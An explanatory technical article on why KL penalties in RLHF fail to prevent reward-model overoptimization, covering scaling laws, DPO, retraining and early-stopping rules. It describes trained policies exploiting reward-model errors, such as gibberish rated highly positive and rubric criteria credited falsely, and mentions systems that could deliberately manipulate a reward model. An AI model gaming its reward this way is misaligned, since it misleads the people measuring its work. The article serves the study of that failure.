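# When KL regularization fails to prevent reward overoptimization

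## Reward models and the KL penalty

KL regularization limits how much a language model changes during reinforcement learning. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text and train it to produce responses that earn high rewards. Without a restraint, this training can lead to very badly written responses that still score very well. Developers therefore reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

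In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a separate neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Because these predictions contain errors, optimizing the reward too hard can make responses worse even as the reward keeps rising, a failure called overoptimization. The KL penalty is the usual defence, and whether it works depends on details of both the reward and the penalty.

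### From human comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a textbook-length treatment of today's standard account, which has three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Third, they optimize the language model against the reward model's score.

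Labelers compare outputs instead of scoring them because people are poor at giving absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler et al. (2019) tried asking labelers for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that the ratings drifted as training went on. They settled on asking labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon et al. (2020) asked labelers to choose between two summaries of the same Reddit post, and gathered about 65,000 such comparisons.

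A reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its final layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of a prediction of the next word. Training fits those numbers to the choices through a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(labeler prefers response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, it predicts that labelers choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the labeler's choice. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

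There are two common ways to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler and colleagues repeated this for two million responses per run. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses, and the frozen starting model the *reference policy*. The other method, best-of-n, draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues described it as a mildly optimized policy that needs no training.

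Both methods optimize the reward model's score, which departs from what the designers want for several reasons. One is how labelers judge the outputs. In the 2019 summarization experiments, the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labelers were rewarding copying as a shortcut to accuracy, because it is easy to check. Another reason is that the reward model has limited capacity and learns from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of text. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs by adding "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing anecdotes, where nobody is asking for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three, and their 6.7-billion-parameter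 model did so about one time in four.

It helps to write this as an equation. Let V be the true reward, meaning what the designers want, and let X be the error. The proxy reward U, the number that training maximizes, is then

U = V + X.

For any particular response, X is a fixed number, which is large and positive if the reward model badly overrates that response. X has a distribution only because responses are drawn at random from the reference policy. Much of the later theory depends on how often such a draw produces an extreme value of X.

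### Measuring drift

Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy. The KL divergence of π from π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, then average over what the trained policy now produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability.

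Suppose the task is to summarize a post and only three summaries are possible. Summary A is terse, B is good, and C is the terse one with a needless "What should I do?" at the end. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After some training the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then

KL = 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.22 + 0 + 0.80 ≈ 0.58 nats.

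The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in this example gives 0.50. Because the average is taken over the trained policy's outputs, the divergence increases a lot when the trained policy often produces outputs that the reference policy rarely produced, but only a little when it stops producing outputs that the reference policy did produce.

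Real language models have too many possible responses to sum over, so, as Lambert explains, trainers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated without sampling. As long as the n draws are effectively all different, it is log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 nats for n = 512. For comparison, a policy that always gave a response which the reference policy gave once in 22,000 attempts would have a divergence of 10 nats.

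### The penalized objective and its optimum

KL regularization replaces the goal "maximize the average of U" with

maximize E[U] − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward under the policy and λ, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of drift in units of reward per nat. (Many papers write β for λ.) The idea is older than language models. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov in 2007 and Kappen and colleagues in 2012, which Jaques and colleagues then brought to text and dialogue. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to large pretrained language models, and according to Lambert most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include it.

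The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Written out in full, the objective is

Σ π(y) · [ U(y) − λ log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ].

Since U(y) equals λ log exp(U(y)/λ), the two terms combine into

−λ Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp(U(y)/λ) ) ).

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

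π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/λ) / Z.

Substituting π\* turns the objective into λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(U/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The derivation requires Z to be finite, which can fail when rewards have heavy tails.

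Made-up rewards for the three summaries illustrate the formula. Only B is good, so V is 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 2, so U is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

| | A | B | C | Average U | Average V | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| λ = 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
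| λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.05 | 2.02 |

A large λ leaves the policy almost unchanged. A small λ puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring summary, which here is the wrong one, so the average true reward ends far below its starting value. Because the score U is the true reward V plus the error X, the multiplier exp(U/λ) equals exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ). A response therefore gains exactly as much from one unit of error as from one unit of true reward, and changing λ strengthens or weakens both effects together.

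In practice, training only approximates π\*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model by sampling. After two million responses, their policy still earned noticeably less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### Penalties and budgets

With a fixed λ, the designer chooses how heavily to penalize drift from the starting model, but the amount of drift depends on training and can be hard to predict. In three runs by Stiennon and colleagues with the same reward model and starting model, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold. Two further runs at 0.05, with other reward models, finished at 18.0 and 14.0 nats.

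With a KL budget, the designer fixes a ceiling on the divergence instead of fixing λ. The best policy still has the tilted form π\*, with λ set so that the divergence equals the ceiling. In the example above, a budget of 0.30 nats and a penalty with λ = 1 give the same policy. If the reward changes while the budget and λ stay fixed, the two can give different policies. Suppose the reward model had overrated C by 20 instead of 2. With λ kept at 5, the probability of C under the optimal policy would jump from 0.13 to 0.85 and the divergence from 0.01 to about 1.5 nats, because a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. A ceiling of 0.01 nats would have limited the probability of C to roughly 0.14.

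Ziegler and colleagues fixed λ for summarization, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they used a controller to adjust λ during training, because they had noticed that runs with the same λ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. At each update, the controller computes the relative error, (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies λ by one plus a tenth of the result. With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, λ rises by 1%. At 15 nats, the error is clipped and λ rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. λ falls when the measured KL is below the target. The targets were 10 nats for continuing a passage in a positive tone and 6 for vivid description.

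A controller steers the KL divergence towards a target but doesn't guarantee reaching it, so some researchers add a cut-off. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive λ and discarded any run that ended above 20 nats, because larger divergences had tended to come with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

### Why designers expected the penalty to work

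The 2019 and 2020 papers give overlapping reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response. In the style tasks, labelers judged only tone or vividness, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty should also limit overoptimization by keeping the policy's outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on. Much of that text was written by the reference policy or models close to it. The reward model should be fairly accurate on similar text, but there is no reason to trust it on text that is very different.

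Early evidence supported the KL penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it and trained a model towards positive sentiment, the model produced nearly the same string of repeated words and exclamation marks whatever the prompt. The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated this gibberish 99.97% positive. A bonus for varied output did not help, so the penalty evidently worked by pulling the model towards ordinary language, not just by keeping its output varied.

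The same paper also reports an accidental failure. A coding error reversed the reward, but the KL penalty still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so overnight the model learned to write only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept this text fluent but did not correct the objective.

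The KL penalty slows useful changes to the model even when the reward is sound. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposed weighting the penalty at each token by the starting model's certainty, which allows more exploration where that certainty is low. This did better than the standard penalty in experiments on addition problems.

The original argument for the KL penalty as a defence against reward errors assumes that the reward model is accurate on text the reference policy produces, and that a small KL divergence keeps the policy within that text. The three summaries show how each assumption can fail. The reference policy already produced the overrated summary C one time in ten, so the reward model's error was on text it was assumed to score accurately. At λ = 1, a drift of only 0.30 nats more than tripled C's frequency. Real reward models might have less serious errors than this toy example.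 Stiennon and colleagues did not know how far they could optimize against their reward model before its scores became useless, so they trained a series of increasingly optimized policies to find out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, later quantified the effect of such optimization for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

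## How true reward rises and then falls as the policy drifts

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires judging the true reward of outputs from many policies at many stages of training, and human labels cost too much for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. They defined the gold model's score as the true reward V. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labeled by the gold model.

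The starting policies were GPT-3 models that the team had fine-tuned on human-written answers. These policies wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the team always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. The team generated 100,000 such comparisons and held out a tenth to test the proxies. Then they optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. Except in one experiment on the KL penalty, their PPO runs didn't use one, so the policy could keep drifting as long as training continued. After the experiments, they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

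One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among a hundred, the top response was about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times as high as the sponge's and a negative gold score. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge. Results on single prompts are this erratic, so the trends appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, but this set-up treats its scores as the truth.

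### Two laws

On average, the gold score rose with the KL divergence, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root d behaves like a distance. In terms of d, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the average gold score:

best-of-n: V(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V(d) = d(α − β log d)

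The constants α and β come from fitting the curves separately for each method and proxy. (This β is not the penalty coefficient.) Broadly, α describes the initial rise, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score as drift increases.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at the peak and, since KL is d squared, four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is e times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large.

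If x is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, the gain as a fraction of the peak gain is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. The constants drop out, so the same table applies to every proxy:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
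| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

A designer who misjudges where the peak is by a factor of two in either direction still keeps most of the gain. With larger mistakes, stopping too late loses much more true reward than stopping too soon.

The best-of-n law predicted gold scores well on data the researchers had not seen when they chose its form. Their earlier results stopped at n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 999/1,000 = 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. They fitted the curve to those results and then tested it at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is 11.00 − 1.00 = 10.00 nats. The test covered a fairly short range, because sixty times as many samples increased d, the square root of the KL divergence, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

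The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. The team fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part, but they had already seen full runs when they chose the formula. It also cannot be right near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the new formula extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope, but it needs a third constant, and the best fits had values of γ so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic. The proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but no formula fitted them well.

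### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies were more robust. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Because β appears in an exponential in the formula for the peak, a small reduction in β can move the peak a long way. With made-up constants α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. If β is 0.35, the peak moves to 41 nats and the gain rises to 2.2.

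Larger reward models also helped when the reward model was a language model that reads two stories and states which is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used such judges to train story-writing policies in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model served as the gold judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge gave the best results for a 4-billion-parameter policy, so extra capacity still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy.

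Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimizing against them barely improved the gold score. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons, extra passes over the data made little difference, as the loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β showed no clear trend.

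Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for that missing trend. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. This peak grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could separate it from √log M only for the larger proxies trained on noise-free labels. Either way, the returns to data are very slow, since √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. One smooth curve fits that whole range, so the threshold near 2,000 may be peculiar to the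 older models.

Aouad and colleagues also offer an explanation of why true reward should rise in proportion to d at first. Suppose that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then implies that a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average true reward by at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or √2 · σd. No policy can do better than this, however good its reward model. At 10 nats the ceiling is about 4.5 standard deviations.

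Limited data set a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. The best of m normally distributed rewards averages only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The KL budget should therefore grow roughly as log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

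This theory explains the rise and the ceiling but not the fall. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, and maximizing it cannot lower the true reward on average. Trained reward models have errors that the proof leaves out, and the β term in the two laws describes the effect of those errors.

Accuracy on a fixed test set looks like a poor guide to how a reward model will hold up under optimization. Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal loss on held-out data would withstand optimization equally well, whatever combination of size and data had produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. The results of Raychev and colleagues point the other way. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories than judges that answered directly. Yet the direct judges produced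 policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within a single training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself was the problem.

### Does a larger policy overoptimize sooner?

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not find the reward model's errors more quickly. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The result held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers acknowledged that two policy sizes are limited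 evidence.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A weak model determined the reward by checking each answer to a medical prompt against a list of criteria, while a panel of three stronger models provided the reference judgement. The panel gave larger policies higher scores. But it also rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak model newly credited during training, and that share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes.

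The story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the 2022 result. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating after about 130 training steps and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and two smaller ones peaked at about step 460, near the end of the run. The 2022 result concerns KL divergence rather than steps, so the two findings could both be true if the larger policy drifted further with each step. With a direct judge, larger policies did better and showed no such early decline.

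### Why KL cannot compare methods

Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. Best-of-n only selects among the reference policy's own responses, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update starts from the previous update's policy, and without a penalty nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

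Much of this drift need not affect the reward. Suppose training makes a policy open every response with a phrase that the reference policy used once in 1,000 responses, and that the phrase changes neither the proxy nor the gold score. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the total for best-of-1,000 sampling. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

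PPO can reach much larger KL divergences than best-of-n. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran PPO beyond 200 nats, whereas best-of-n would need about 10²² responses per prompt to reach 50. Equal KL divergences do not imply equal amounts of optimization, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

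### Retraining the reward model

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate how much this should help. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one earns (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

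V(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score, but it does not reduce any losses already reflected in α. The peak moves to k times the original distance, with k times the original gain, so four rounds would allow four times the improvement of one. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large k, because for a fixed d its predicted reward grows without limit. The researchers expected it to fail once each round became too short.

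Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The most reliable approach was to train each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its original state. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, although they still diverged at high KL, which the averages partly hid. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

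Wolf's team did not fit the 2022 formula to these curves, but the results don't match its assumptions well. A proxy trained on a growing pool of comparisons improves each round, so β should fall and the gains should exceed the formula's prediction. Instead, the gains levelled off. When the policy restarts each round, the distances from separate rounds also no longer sum to the total distance. The version closest to the formula, in which each round continues from the last round's policy, did badly. Policies that had overoptimized early did not recover, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This was not an entirely fair test, because the formula divides a fixed distance into short stages, while every round here ran for 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to overoptimize.

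### Methods without a separate reward model

Some popular training methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the formula for the optimal penalized policy, π\* = π₀ exp(U/λ)/Z, and solves it for the reward:

U(y) = λ log( π\*(y)/π₀(y) ) + λ log Z.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z cancels. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons by treating λ log(π/π₀) as each response's score. The policy serves as its own reward model, and training needs no separate proxy or new samples. Two variants use different losses: IPO penalizes the squared difference between the score gap and a fixed margin, while SLiC applies no penalty once the gap reaches the margin.

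Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with all three methods, using about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tried seven values of λ and had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries against human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell, just as the gold score had in 2022. Many runs did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. A smaller experiment with Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses showed the same pattern.

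The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized. In these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models are more robust, so these results do not contradict the finding that policy size makes little difference.

It is less obvious why these methods overoptimize, since training never scores an unfamiliar response. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the loss depends only on responses in the dataset and does not determine the probabilities of the others. Suppose labelers are evenly split between two responses, the reference policy gives both the same probability, and a third response never appears in the data. The loss is at its minimum whenever the first two have equal probabilities, whether that means 50% each or 1% each with 98% on the third.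 In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

### How well the laws hold up

The rise and fall is well established and has appeared in several model families, with and without a separate reward model. The exact formulas are less certain. The reinforcement learning law fitted the win rates of Rafailov and colleagues well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. Under both laws, losses also eventually grow without limit, whereas a win rate cannot fall below zero, so at high divergences at least one constant or the formula itself would have to change.

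Recent work has not settled which curve is right for reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on data without training a policy. They used best-of-n and an idealized version of the penalized optimum, computed by reweighting sampled responses. Raychev and colleagues trained policies, but only smoothed KL measurements survive from their experiments, and they chose not to fit a curve to them.

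Another weakness of all these experiments is that they measure true reward with a model instead of people. In one story-writing run with a direct judge, 94% of the policy's outputs began with the same line when its gold rating peaked. The gold judge clearly favoured the best outputs from direct judges over those from reasoning judges, but a different and much larger model preferred them in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Gao and colleagues recognized that a gold model leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want. They also cautioned against extrapolating their laws to systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models in their experiments could not do.

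## Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran one experiment with a KL penalty. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy several times against a reward model of the same size, using a different penalty coefficient λ each time, and plotted the proxy and gold scores against the KL divergence.

The KL penalty did not measurably change the reward–KL frontier, the curve of true reward (measured by the gold score) reached at each KL divergence. Policies at the same divergence had the same gold score, whether the penalty was strong, weak or absent. The penalty affected how far each policy drifted. With a strong penalty, the divergence levelled off and the gold score settled early. The researchers compared this to early stopping, because training without a penalty and halting at the same divergence would have given the same gold score.

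At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty earned more proxy reward than unpenalized ones. The penalty discourages drift, so it favours changes that earn a lot of proxy reward per nat. The researchers could not measure any improvement in gold score, so all the extra proxy reward was error, though one might expect at least part of it to be real. They left the penalty out of their other experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

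The researchers had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they had mostly used default settings for PPO. The unpenalized runs were also already somewhat restrained, because PPO discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting model. The experiment therefore compared PPO's restraint alone with that restraint plus an explicit penalty. PPO's restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the researchers said they did not know why.

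Rafailov and colleagues cite this work for the claim that a KL penalty alone is inadequate to prevent reward hacking. The claim is fair for an arbitrary λ. But if the penalty acts like early stopping, some value of λ would have ended the run at the peak of the gold score, although that value is difficult to find.

### What the coefficient chooses

A short calculation shows why a penalty can behave this way. Suppose the proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, as it roughly did in the 2022 experiments. If the proxy reward is a·d, the penalized objective is

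a·d − λd².

Its slope is a − 2λd, so the optimum is at

d = a/(2λ), where the KL divergence is a²/(4λ²).

This is exact for the optimal policy π\* when the reference policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution. If these rewards have standard deviation s, multiplying each probability by exp(U/λ) raises the average proxy reward by s²/λ at a KL divergence of s²/(2λ²), so a = √2 · s.

Under this formula, halving λ quadruples the KL divergence. In the summarization runs by Stiennon and colleagues, halving λ raised the divergence fivefold, which is fairly close.

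The true reward does not appear in a/(2λ). If true reward depends only on d, then λ chooses a point on a curve whose shape it cannot alter. The reinforcement learning law puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), so the right coefficient is

λ = (a/2) · exp(1 − α/β).

Since d is inversely proportional to λ, a policy trained with half the right coefficient moves twice the right distance and keeps about 61% of the peak gain. If the coefficient is too small by a factor of e (about 2.72), the policy keeps none of the gain. If the coefficient is a quarter of the right size, the true reward ends further below its starting value than the peak was above it. If the coefficient is four times too large, the policy still keeps 60% of the gain.

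A designer who sees only the proxy reward cannot tell which of these cases applies. For example, two hypothetical reward models could both have a = 1.8 and α = 1, but β = 0.4 for the first and 0.7 for the second. If a policy is trained against each with λ = 0.2, both runs end at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a proxy gain of 8.1. The first policy gains 1.8 in true reward, which is almost exactly the maximum possible, while the second ends 0.24 below its starting value. The best λ for the second run would have been about 0.59, which would have stopped it at 2.4 nats with a true reward gain of 1.1.

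### Finding where to stop

Designers can also fix the proxy score at which training should end, instead of fixing λ or a KL budget. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for systems with several rule-based rewards, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts it to a single learned reward model. Designers first train policies without a KL penalty and plot gold scores against proxy scores to find the proxy score at which the gold score peaks. They then train a policy to reach that proxy score while staying as close as possible to the starting model.

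During the second step, the algorithm adjusts a weight on the reward until the policy meets the target. This weight acts as 1/λ, so the ideal solution is again π\*, but the designer doesn't have to guess λ. The target comes from the gold scores collected in the first step, though, and it may be slightly off. If penalized policies earn more proxy reward at each KL divergence, as they did in 2022, the constrained policy will reach the target at a lower divergence than the unpenalized runs used to set it. It would then stop short of the peak, which does less harm than going past it.

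*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule, with a proof, that does not require measuring true reward during training. The rule applies to decision problems with a limited number of states and represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The average proxy reward and the average true reward are both linear in these coordinates, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase. Let θ be the angle between the two directions.

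At first, training can move the policy straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises as long as θ is less than 90°. But only some combinations of frequencies are possible, because no frequency can be negative and the frequencies must be consistent with how actions lead from one state to another. The possible combinations form a shape with flat faces. When the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, which turns it away from the proxy's direction. After such a turn, the proxy reward can keep rising while the path points more than 90° away from the true reward's direction, which makes the true reward fall.

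Suppose the proxy's direction is within an angle θ of the true reward's. If the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it is at most φ + θ away from the direction of true reward, and the true reward cannot fall while that sum is below 90°. Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. That threshold is 50% of the steepest rate for θ = 30° and 87% for θ = 60°, so training should stop sooner when the proxy is less trustworthy.

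To use the rule, a designer must know θ, or at least an upper limit on it. This is less than knowing the true reward, but θ still depends on how the proxy relates to the true reward, which training on the proxy cannot reveal. The exact rule is also impractical to compute because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the experiments used an approximation.

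In those experiments, the rule always prevented a fall from the peak, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss occurs because the rule has to allow for the worst true reward function within the permitted angle, and the actual one is usually less adverse.

A KL penalty works on a similar principle. At the penalized optimum, one more nat of KL divergence would raise the proxy reward by λ, so training stops when the gain per nat falls below that threshold. The 2023 rule derives its threshold from a limit on the proxy's error, but it measures distances between action frequencies instead of KL divergences, so it does not supply a value of λ for a language model.

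### Penalized training as Bayesian inference

Two policies can have the same true reward and the same KL divergence and still behave differently, so some researchers value the penalty for the kind of policy it produces. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, even if the reward is perfect. A model trained this way to write good poems would write only the best one. In practice, training on reward alone has reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code.

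With a penalty, the optimum is π\* = π₀ exp(U/λ)/Z, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy π₀ is the prior, and exp(U/λ) measures how strongly the reward favours each response. In the earlier example with three summaries, the reference policy produced the good summary B three times as often as the overrated summary C, so the prior odds of C against B were 1 to 3. The reward model scored C one unit higher than B. At λ = 1, this evidence multiplies the odds by e, or 2.72, to about 0.9 to 1. At λ = 0.25, it multiplies them by 55, to 18 to 1. Removing the penalty amounts to treating the reward as certain.

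The derivation of π\* showed that maximizing the penalized objective means minimizing the KL divergence from π to π\*. Training therefore means finding the available policy closest to π\*, which is a Bayesian posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

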